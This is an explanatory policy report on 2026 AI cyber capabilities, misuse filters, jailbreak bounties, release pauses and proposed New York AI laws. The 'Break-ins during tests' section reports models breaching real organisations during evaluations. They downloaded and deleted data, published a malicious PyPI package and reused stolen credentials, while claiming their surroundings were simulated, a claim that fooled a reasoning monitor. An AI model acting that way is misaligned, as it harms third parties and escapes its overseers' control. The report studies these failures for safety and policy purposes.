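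Anthropic's system card for the June models reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because filters catch those tasks and pass them to Opus 4.8. The public therefore got a Mythos-class model for most work and something close to Opus 4.8 for hacking. The April limit was still largely in force as far as what strangers could do to other people's software.

Vetting examines a person or organisation, usually once, while a filter examines each request, whoever sends it. A developer can therefore sell a filtered model to millions of people it knows nothing about. But the model still has the dangerous ability, so the public's safety depends on the filter working every time somebody tries to get past it.

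Anthropic had reasonable evidence that the June filters were strong. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win rewards for finding a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request) and found none, though Britain's AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't rule out such methods, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough for its staff to catch first. To help catch them, it began keeping business customers' traffic with Mythos-class models for 30 days, since some attacks show up only across many requests.

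Despite that evidence, the government's export-control order forced both models offline in June. They returned with an extra filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this filter blocks the jailbreak technique behind the order in over 99% of cases. So a technique serious enough to worry the government had got through all the testing before release.

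The June announcement also helps explain how Anthropic went from needing "far stronger safeguards" to having them in eighteen days. The company wrote that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". A developer can have a strict filter ready much sooner than a precise one if it is willing to block many harmless requests, and in this case honest users had some of theirs blocked.

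### What the filters cost security workers

Anthropic said in June that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions don't involve security, though, so the average is a poor guide to how often the filters affect penetration testers, whose routine work consists of requests the filters are designed to block.

Most of the people affected are honest, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose customers hold a million sessions about security and 1,000 of them are malicious. A filter that stops 99% of the malicious sessions and 5% of the others will stop 990 malicious sessions and 49,950 honest ones. About 98% of the sessions it stops are honest, even though the filter is quite accurate.

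An answer from Opus 4.8 is better than none, but the filter exists because of the difference between the two models. In June, the maintainer of the clinic's booking app could pay for Anthropic's best public model and still have an older one search for flaws.

Anthropic loosened the limits with its September release. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that customers could now use Fable to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. It also said that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect the cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60% less often per session. The number fell again in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early tests recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

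If both reductions applied to the same work, 100 blocks under Fable 5 would become 40 under Fable 5.1 and 16 under Fable 5.2. This is a rough guide, because the November tests covered more products than Claude Code. Fewer blocks could also mean either that the filters became more precise or that they merely became more lenient. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's. It had commissioned tests of Fable 5.1 from two outside organisations and automated tests from the security company Gray Swan, and it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

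Part of the September reduction came from a change in which work Anthropic allowed, rather than from greater precision. Five months after it withheld Mythos Preview, anyone could use a newer Mythos-class model to look for flaws in source code. The change fits the company's own evidence that the jump in April was in writing exploits. Graham's wording on 5 October was also more exact than it may have sounded, because by then exploiting flaws was one of the few security tasks that Anthropic still kept from ordinary Fable users.

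Opening the search to every customer will probably add to open-source maintainers' backlog, unless those customers mostly fix their own code.

The clinic's maintainer can now ask Fable to search the app's source code. If the search turns up a suspicious flaw, Fable still won't write the exploit that would show how serious it is, so the maintainer has to apply for verification or use a weaker model. If the clinic bought the app from another company and has only the finished program, the September rules redirect the search itself. Both the exploit and the search are ordinary needs for a defender.

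### The restricted versions

Anthropic at first gave only US organisations access to Mythos 5.1, although Project Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by then. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work to apply for the newest version.

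Enterprise customers who only want their code checked don't need to apply. Pogorelec reports that they can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product. Anthropic thus offers the same model in three forms: with strict filters for the public, as a scanner for Enterprise customers, and with fewer filters for vetted specialists.

The restricted models have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists results on CyScenarioBench's attack exercises and on CVE Rediscovery, which measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again.

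| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |

Epoch AI listed Mythos Preview at 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, although the tasks may have changed since. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics" of Mythos 5.1 across scanning campaigns, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

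The Opus 5.5 row is the hardest to reconcile with a policy based on the Mythos name. Opus is the line that Anthropic recommends for everyday work, and without its safeguards Opus 5.5 beats Mythos 5.1 on both tests. By November, Anthropic's standard product therefore had, behind filters, an ability that only vetted users could get in September. Anthropic accounts for this by including unfiltered security work with Opus 5.5 in its vetting programme. But a law or company promise that restricted "Mythos-class" models by name would not cover Opus 5.5, though it should.

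Anthropic again restricted access without citing a written threshold. It placed Mythos 5.1 in the "lower category" of cyber risk under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate set of company rules, but called it the strongest model for cybersecurity it had released. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement what result would have put the model in a higher category, or what the company would then have had to do.

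### Break-ins during tests

Filters and vetting apply to customers. Developers usually switch the filters off when they test a model's hacking skills, to see what it can do without them. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during such tests.

The discovery began when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A later search found the fourth.

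In all four cases the exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge with an invented target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it recognised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it was unable to abandon its task.

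The Mythos 5 case was the most serious. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

No limit on customers could have prevented these incidents. The research model broke into strangers' accounts even though Anthropic never intended to release it generally. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, three months before Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview to protect other people's software, but the company did not discover the incident until August.

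In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it reports re-running Mythos 5 from various points in the incident after editing the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

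Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it considered biased reasoning, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also found that they did not hide their actions, coordinate with other copies or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, but more harshly than it had six weeks earlier. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check that part of the analysis.

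When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in the recreation, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do this on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had said the same thing during the original incident, when it was false.

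Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but the filters were off because the testers wanted them off. A separate monitor, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

Isolating the test computers properly would also have prevented the four incidents, as Anthropic points out, but a fifth incident did not involve an isolation mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Britain's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took a series of unauthorised actions. Stopping outside testing would be a poor remedy, because it is one of the few ways to check a developer's claims about a model. But each tester adds another place where the model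 runs without its usual safeguards.

Anthropic paused some of its own work after the incidents and had resumed most of it under new safeguards by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Outside partners must now meet requirements before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity filters.

### The pause of 30 November

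Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic changed course again, pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists the pause among the voluntary steps the company had already taken, and also proposes principles for AI legislation. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way to ensure that safety and security measures keep pace with development.

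The April decision covered one finished model, and Anthropic published test results to justify it. The November pause covers new frontier models as a group, including some that nobody outside the company has seen. Anthropic now holds new models back by default until it is satisfied with the filters. That is closer to what Jumaane Williams asked for at the hearing, except that the company still decides when it has done enough.

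Anthropic did not publish a standard for the filters with either decision. After April, it took nine weeks to decide that the filters were good enough for Fable 5. Customers and legislators have no better way to predict when the current pause will end.

The pause also cost Anthropic less at first than keeping its best model off the market had in April. It applies only to new models, so Anthropic's best model stayed on sale in November. Anthropic had released its three Fable models 84 and 69 days apart. At that pace the next would have arrived between mid-January and early February, so for the first several weeks customers could not have told the pause from the normal schedule. Anthropic can also still give a new model to vetted organisations, because the pause is on general release.

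Amodei's other measures affect more of the company's work than anything in the April decision. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. More than 100 technical employees are moving from advancing the models to projects that include alignment. Amodei could extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

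As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

These steps address some of the risks that customer limits don't cover. Better protection of the weights makes it harder for a thief to take a model and run it without filters. Better alignment could reduce the recklessness that Anthropic found in its September assessment, though Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. But fourteen days is short, given that a configuration mistake from January went undetected until August.

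Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market. She also noted that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. The rise in the share price doesn't show that the pause was insincere, but it suggests that investors did not expect it to be very expensive.

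### What other developers did

OpenAI had acted on a similar worry in August, when it introduced new safety practices after finding that its coming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was arguing that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, but it paused their general release three and a half months later.

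The two companies' methods are otherwise similar. Axios reported in September that both release some models to selected partners first and have slowed or paused others. By November, OpenAI had Astra and a separate model called GPT-6 Cyber, a division that looks like Anthropic's between Fable and Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, after its own test incident, introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic said it had built a similar tool.

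Google's release policy is harder to compare because Anthropic's November results include Gemini 4 Carbon on many tests but have no cybersecurity score for it. Google had the same trouble with testing. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reports that Google confirmed the break-ins.

The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it took a different approach and removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so removing the material reversed about a sixth of the gain. After Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, it could no longer vet users, add a filter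 or pause the release.

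## Could anyone outside Anthropic have checked or required the decision?

No American law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the company didn't need government permission to sell it. The closest laws dealt with disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January, required large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they deployed, but it gave the state no power to block a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 and signed a bill revising it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The revision was signed eleven days before Anthropic announced the model, but the Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

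Congress had passed nothing comparable. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) describes a 2017 bill that failed to pass and nine closed-door Senate forums that led to a roadmap but no legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then created a Justice Department task force to sue states over such laws. Colorado, the first state it targeted, removed most of the substance from its law five weeks after the suit.

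### What Anthropic told Congress

Later in April, Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on its new model in a classified session, and OpenAI held a separate one, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A committee aide said the briefings covered what such models meant for critical infrastructure and touched on Chinese campaigns to copy American models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do and what this means for national security.

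A briefing like this informs officials but gives them little power to check a company's decisions. Anthropic had already made its decision, and the staff couldn't change it. One advantage of a classified session over a public hearing is that a company can discuss flaws nobody has fixed yet. But voters can't learn what the staff heard or whether anyone challenged it.

In a letter on 10 August, some members of Congress urged the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They cited the recent news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked other organisations during tests. Eight weeks later, the companies' representatives testified under oath before the New York City Council.

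### What the RAISE Act would have required

If the RAISE Act had been in force in April, Anthropic would have had to explain itself to the state, but it could still have sold the model to anyone. The act's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Anthropic easily exceeds the revenue threshold, and Mythos Preview probably exceeds the computing threshold.

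Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's members were using Mythos Preview to search their own software, so their restricted access would have counted as deployment even though the public could not buy the model.

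The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report, and Anthropic's card of 7 April would probably have met most of the requirements. But many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the report would have been late unless they were mainly evaluating the model during that time. There is a similar dispute over whether Anthropic missed the deadline in its own policy, but under the Act the state's attorney general could have taken the company to court over a late report.

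The Act also requires a large developer to publish a framework that sets out its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it responds to them, and then to comply with that framework. This could make a voluntary promise enforceable. The requirement would not have helped much with Mythos Preview, because the Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

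A criminal who asks a model for an exploit and then personally directs the attack is supervising it. Much of what Anthropic feared in April was this kind of attack, which seems to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. Anthropic's own policy had a similar gap. A company could therefore comply fully with the Act without ever deciding how good at writing exploits a model can be and still go on general sale.

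The duty to report accidents is also narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an incident counts only if it involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September probably don't qualify, because nobody was hurt, the reported damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found that the models had not hidden what they were doing. Anthropic would also not have had to report the forum users who reportedly got into Mythos Preview in April, since there is no sign that they took its weights or injured anyone.

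State officials could still have learned things the public did not. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview widely since February. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From 2028, the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

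The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for being considered large. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

One provision prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The ban covers overstating a risk as well as hiding one, so it could apply if Anthropic exaggerated the danger for publicity, as some suspect. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The April results have held up well in outside tests, so a case against Anthropic over its main claim would probably have failed.

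### The Council's ten bills

The package Speaker Menin unveiled on 25 September goes further than the RAISE Act in several ways. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion piece opposing most of the package, summarises the main bills. Tomkowitz (2026) responded to the bills for the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby.

| Introduction | What it would do | The Chamber's position |
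|---|---|---|
| 2599 | Set rules for chatbots | Could catch ordinary customer-service tools |
| 2600 | Let people sue AI companies over harm that follows from poor safeguards | Opposes |
| 2601 | Make companies report AI incidents | Accepts the aim, wants time to verify facts |
| 2602 | Require third-party validation and a kill switch | Wants it limited to high-risk uses, with no mandatory approval |
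| 2603 | Require disclosures about AI tools and ban misleading safety claims | Could catch routine business software |
| 2605 | Pay whistleblowers a share of fines | Opposes |
| 504 | Address deceptive deepfakes | Accepts the aim, wants careful tailoring |

Tomkowitz raised no specific objection to the other three, Introductions 2604, 2606 and 161. The Chamber supports emergency planning and protection for employees and contractors who report safety concerns in good faith, and that support probably extends to at least some of these bills.

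All ten were still proposals when the Chamber published its testimony on 26 October.

### Validation before sale

Introduction 2602, which Menin sponsors, is the bill closest to the April decision. According to AlleyWatch, the bill would bar anyone from advertising, selling or deploying an AI model in the city until a validator independent of the developer had assessed it. The validator would examine data quality, bias, the model's decisions, privacy, security and anything else that Cyber Command, the city's cybersecurity office, required. Every system would also need a kill switch, which Stan describes as a way for a human to shut the system down.

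The business and the validator each face a penalty of $25,000 per instance. Menin has said the penalty would apply to each agent in a swarm of AI agents. The search that found the old OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview and cost under $20,000. If a company in the city ran a search like that with an unvalidated model, the fine would be $25,000 if the city counted the search as one instance and $25 million if it counted each run as an agent. The smaller fine would more than double the cost of the work, and the larger one would stop almost anyone from trying it.

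The bill would probably have covered Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners. The prohibition applies to offering and deploying a model, regardless of how many customers it has, and Anthropic had published a price for participants. At least one launch partner, JPMorganChase, has its headquarters in Manhattan, and Google has roughly 14,000 employees in New York. If their staff used the model in the city, it would be hard to argue that nobody had deployed it there.

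But the bill would not necessarily have led to the same decision. A model can protect its users' data and resist tampering while also being very good at breaking into other people's software. A validator who took "security" to mean only that protection and resistance could have passed Mythos Preview, and Anthropic would then have been free to sell it to everyone in the city. To prevent that, Cyber Command would have to add a test of how well a model can attack other people's software and decide what level of ability is too high. Anthropic has not published such a level for its own decisions, so the city would have to work one out largely on its own.

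AlleyWatch describes no separate route for a restricted release, so JPMorganChase could not have used a model that failed validation, even to repair its own code. Anthropic chose a restricted release in April. A law with only two categories, "validated" and "not validated", makes that option harder to use, although a validator could perhaps approve a model for a named group under conditions.

Validation also takes time. If defenders have about six months before others catch up, a two-month review uses up a third of that period. Anthropic could have avoided the delay by telling partners not to use the model in New York City, but then the city's banks and hospitals would have been among the last to benefit.

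The kill switch would have made little difference. Anthropic can already turn off a model that runs on computers it controls or rents, and in June it disabled two models for every customer. Turning off a model does not remove an exploit it has already written. The developer of an open-weight model could promise a kill switch only for copies on computers it runs itself.

### Who could have validated it?

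AlleyWatch points out that the bill leaves open who would qualify as a validator and who would certify the validators. In April 2026, few organizations were able to judge Mythos Preview.

Britain's AISI was probably the strongest candidate, because it had its own simulated networks and no financial interest in the result. But it is part of a foreign government, and it is hard to imagine AISI accepting liability for fines from New York City. Its published work on Mythos Preview also covers only hacking ability, while 2602 covers data quality and bias as well. CAISI, the American testing centre, reportedly had the model by 22 April, but it would have been an unlikely partner for the Council because it is part of a federal administration that was trying to discourage local AI laws.

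Private firms were available, and six of them later checked the model's bug reports for Anthropic, but checking whether a reported flaw is real is different from judging whether a model is safe to sell. University researchers produced good tests of exploit-writing within six weeks of the announcement, but Anthropic ran the tests on its models itself. A validator relying on those tests would have needed direct access to the model or had to trust Anthropic for part of the evidence.

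If giving a validator in the city direct access to an unvalidated model counts as deploying it, the bill forbids the step it requires. The RAISE Act avoids this problem by leaving evaluation out of its definition of "deploy", and the Council could use the same wording. The Council would also need rules on how validators isolate a model during tests, since a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside tester helped cause the 2026 break-ins.

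Fining the validator as well as the company gives validators a reason not to approve models too easily, which matters if the developer is paying them. It also gives careful firms a reason to turn down the work, especially while nobody knows how the city would count instances. The Council might be left with validators who are either very expensive or not worried enough about the risk.

Two state bills take a narrower approach. State Senator Gounardes introduced New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) on 15 May, and the lower house's version, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), followed on 29 July. They concern third-party verification that AI developers comply with the state's transparency and safety requirements. This is easier because the verifier compares a company's conduct with written rules and doesn't have to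 decide whether a model is safe. For the same reason, it might have revealed little in April. Anthropic's main policy didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so a verifier could have found the company compliant whether it withheld the model or sold it.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and lawsuits

Outsiders mostly learn about accidents when a company decides to tell them, and the incident-reporting bill, 2601, addresses this weakness. Tomkowitz wants deadlines that leave companies time to verify the facts and judge whether an incident matters. That's reasonable, and Anthropic's experience partly supports it, since the company reversed part of its explanation of the break-ins within six weeks. But a company can report an incident early and state that the cause is unknown. A harder problem is that no deadline helps with an incident the company hasn't noticed, and Anthropic's January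 break-in went unnoticed for months.

Menin argues that whistleblowers should be paid because the public would not know about AI's dangers without insiders. In a statement quoted by Chen, she said they deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard", and encouraged current and former employees to come forward on the record or confidentially. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had opened an online portal for AI workers' reports on 17 September, eight days before Menin unveiled her package.

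Under 2605, a whistleblower would get a share of the fines the city recovers, so there is no reward unless someone breaks a rule. An Anthropic employee who thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous to share even with fifty partners would have had no violation to report in April. With 2602 also in force, an employee could report the sale of an unvalidated model, but even half of a single $25,000 fine would be a small reward for risking a career in AI. Unless the city counts each agent separately, protection from retaliation probably matters more to most employees than the money. AlleyWatch, otherwise critical of the package, calls such protections reasonable.

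Of the bills in the package, 2600 best fits the danger Anthropic described. It would let a person sue an AI company for foreseeable harm when a third party exploits the company's failure to maintain reasonable safeguards. Gioino gives the example of jailbroken tools. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April without good filters, and a thief had used it to steal a clinic's records, the patients could have argued that the company knew what the model could do and sold it anyway. The risk of such a lawsuit gives a company a reason to hold a model back, without an official having to decide in advance which models are too dangerous.

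The patients would have to show which model the thief used, and a competent thief wouldn't leave evidence of that. They would also be relying on the company's own documents to show that the harm was foreseeable. Anthropic published more than 240 pages about Mythos Preview, but a company worried about lawsuits might publish less, and outsiders would then know less about its models. Bill 2603's ban on misleading safety claims restricts false statements, but it does less to stop a company from staying silent, unless the disclosures the bill requires are detailed.

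A company might also be unable to pay for the harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a civil-liberties group, noted that none of the company representatives at the hearing could confirm to Menin that their firms had liability insurance for catastrophic risk. A large developer could cover one clinic's losses, but an attack on thousands of organisations at once might produce claims that no company could meet, and a lawsuit would come too late to prevent the harm.

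### Objections to city rules, and Menin's replies

Tomkowitz's main complaint about 2602 is that it could become a "pre-deployment approval system" for low-risk technology. The Chamber thinks several of the bills define terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" so broadly that they could cover everyday office software. AlleyWatch similarly argues that a Brooklyn accounting firm that uses an AI assistant, or a clinic that uses AI to transcribe appointments, might count as having "deployed" a model it cannot inspect.

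This is the strongest objection, and the Council could answer much of it by rewriting the bill. A threshold based on computing power or revenue, like the ones in the RAISE Act, would still cover Anthropic but exempt the accounting firm. Such a threshold could miss smaller or cheaper models that may eventually write exploits as well as Mythos Preview did, but in the meantime a law can't sensibly treat an appointment scheduler like a frontier model.

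The Chamber also objects that companies would have to comply with standards the city has not yet written. That is a fair description of 2602 for a model like Mythos Preview, because the decisive test would be whatever Cyber Command added later. The Chamber would instead have companies document a risk assessment, with no mandatory approval. Anthropic did roughly that in April, but a company that documented the same results and sold the model anyway would also have complied.

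Tomkowitz suggests that the RAISE Act may make the city's bills unnecessary. The Act and the bills overlap on incident reports and statements about safety, but not on validation, because the Act lets a developer assess its own models and only requires it to describe how it uses outsiders. The Act also does not let private individuals sue.

Menin answers the wider charge of overreach by arguing that New York City regulates barbershops and nail salons, so it should regulate AI too. AlleyWatch replies that a barbershop has an address, while a company may build a model in California, run it on computers in another state and update it continuously. That is true, but a city can regulate what people sell or use within its limits, wherever it was made. New York already does this with hiring software. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 of 2021,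 on automated employment decision tools, as the first of its kind in the country and as an example of cities and states developing their own approaches without a broad national law.

The objection to having many different local rules is stronger. If Chicago, Boston and Austin also required their own validation, a developer might repeat the same work four times or keep its product out of the smaller markets. A startup with 14 employees can't hire another compliance team the way Google can. AlleyWatch expects some companies to block customers in New York or delay launches there, which would leave the city with fewer products, mostly from the largest firms.

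Menin told Gioino that the Council was not trying to stifle innovation and that rules would improve people's faith in AI. She had taught a Columbia University course, "When Cities Take the Lead", about what cities should do when the federal government fails to act, and she regards AI as one of the greatest examples of that failure. Her description of federal inaction is largely accurate. That inaction explains why a city might want to act, but it doesn't explain why 2602 has to cover so much.

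Menin asked the companies to quantify catastrophes, but EPIC's counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, urged the Council to address the harms that AI is already causing New Yorkers. Withholding Mythos Preview does not protect anyone from a model that is biased or mishandles private information. Under 2602, a validator would check bias and privacy protections, among other things, so the bill might help people with EPIC's concerns more than people worried about exploits. But a single validator would have to cover both subjects, and specialists in one are not usually specialists in the other.

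Anthropic's representatives were open to some of the Council's proposals, but that doesn't amount to support for 2602. A company can want regulation and still oppose a particular bill, or prefer a national law to a city's. Readers can check how Graham answered members on each proposal in BetaNYC's searchable transcript.

### The two federal orders in June

In June the federal government took a much more direct role, in two contrasting steps. First, on about 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a framework under which officials could spend up to a month checking the most advanced AI systems for national security risks before their release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to the Associated Press.

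If this framework had existed in April, Anthropic could have given the government a month with Mythos Preview before announcing it. Officials would have had time to form their own view of the model, which a briefing doesn't allow. But the company could have ignored their advice, and a developer with something to hide could have declined to take part. A month is also short for a review that has to cover months of likely progress by rivals. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about a week after Trump signed the order, so officials can't have had a full month to review that model under the new framework.

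The second step was compulsory. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people, to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all customers to comply, presumably because it had no quick way to establish everyone's nationality. It said it did not believe the government's security concern justified the order. Both models became available again on 1 July, with an extra filter.

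The Associated Press also describes growing tension between the two sides, as Anthropic raised concerns about how the US military would use its AI. That tension is a reason to wonder whether the order was only about security, but it isn't evidence that the security concern was invented. The new filter targeted a jailbreak technique that Anthropic's own pre-release testing had missed. The technique may have been a real problem, and the order may still have been a poor way to deal with it.

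In its October analysis, Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare reported that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That request carried more weight because OpenAI had just seen a competitor's best models go offline.

### A company's choice and a government's order

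Anthropic's decision in April and the Commerce Department's order in June both restricted access to a Mythos-class model, but for different people. Anthropic limited access to selected defenders. The order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. For example, it covered a foreign engineer repairing a hospital's software but not an American criminal. In practice everyone lost access, including the defenders, which the security specialists complained about in their June letter.

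A government order has the advantage that a company can't ignore it when a release is profitable. Anthropic could reverse its April decision at any time, and the decision didn't bind other developers. The June order didn't bind them either, since it named only one company's models, but the government could have sent them the same order. Officials also answer to courts and voters in a way that a company's executives don't.

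Government oversight only helps if people can see what the officials are doing. Anthropic published its test results and at least some of its reasons in April, though outsiders couldn't check all of them. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A city council can't examine a secret federal standard any more easily than it can examine Anthropic's unwritten one.

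The June order suggests that the government could have forced some version of the April decision if Anthropic had chosen to sell Mythos Preview to everyone. Officials would have had to learn what the model could do, decide that export controls applied and issue an order. In June, the order came three days after the release of Fable 5, which had filters. Mythos Preview had no filters that Anthropic considered strong enough, and it could write some working exploits in under a day.
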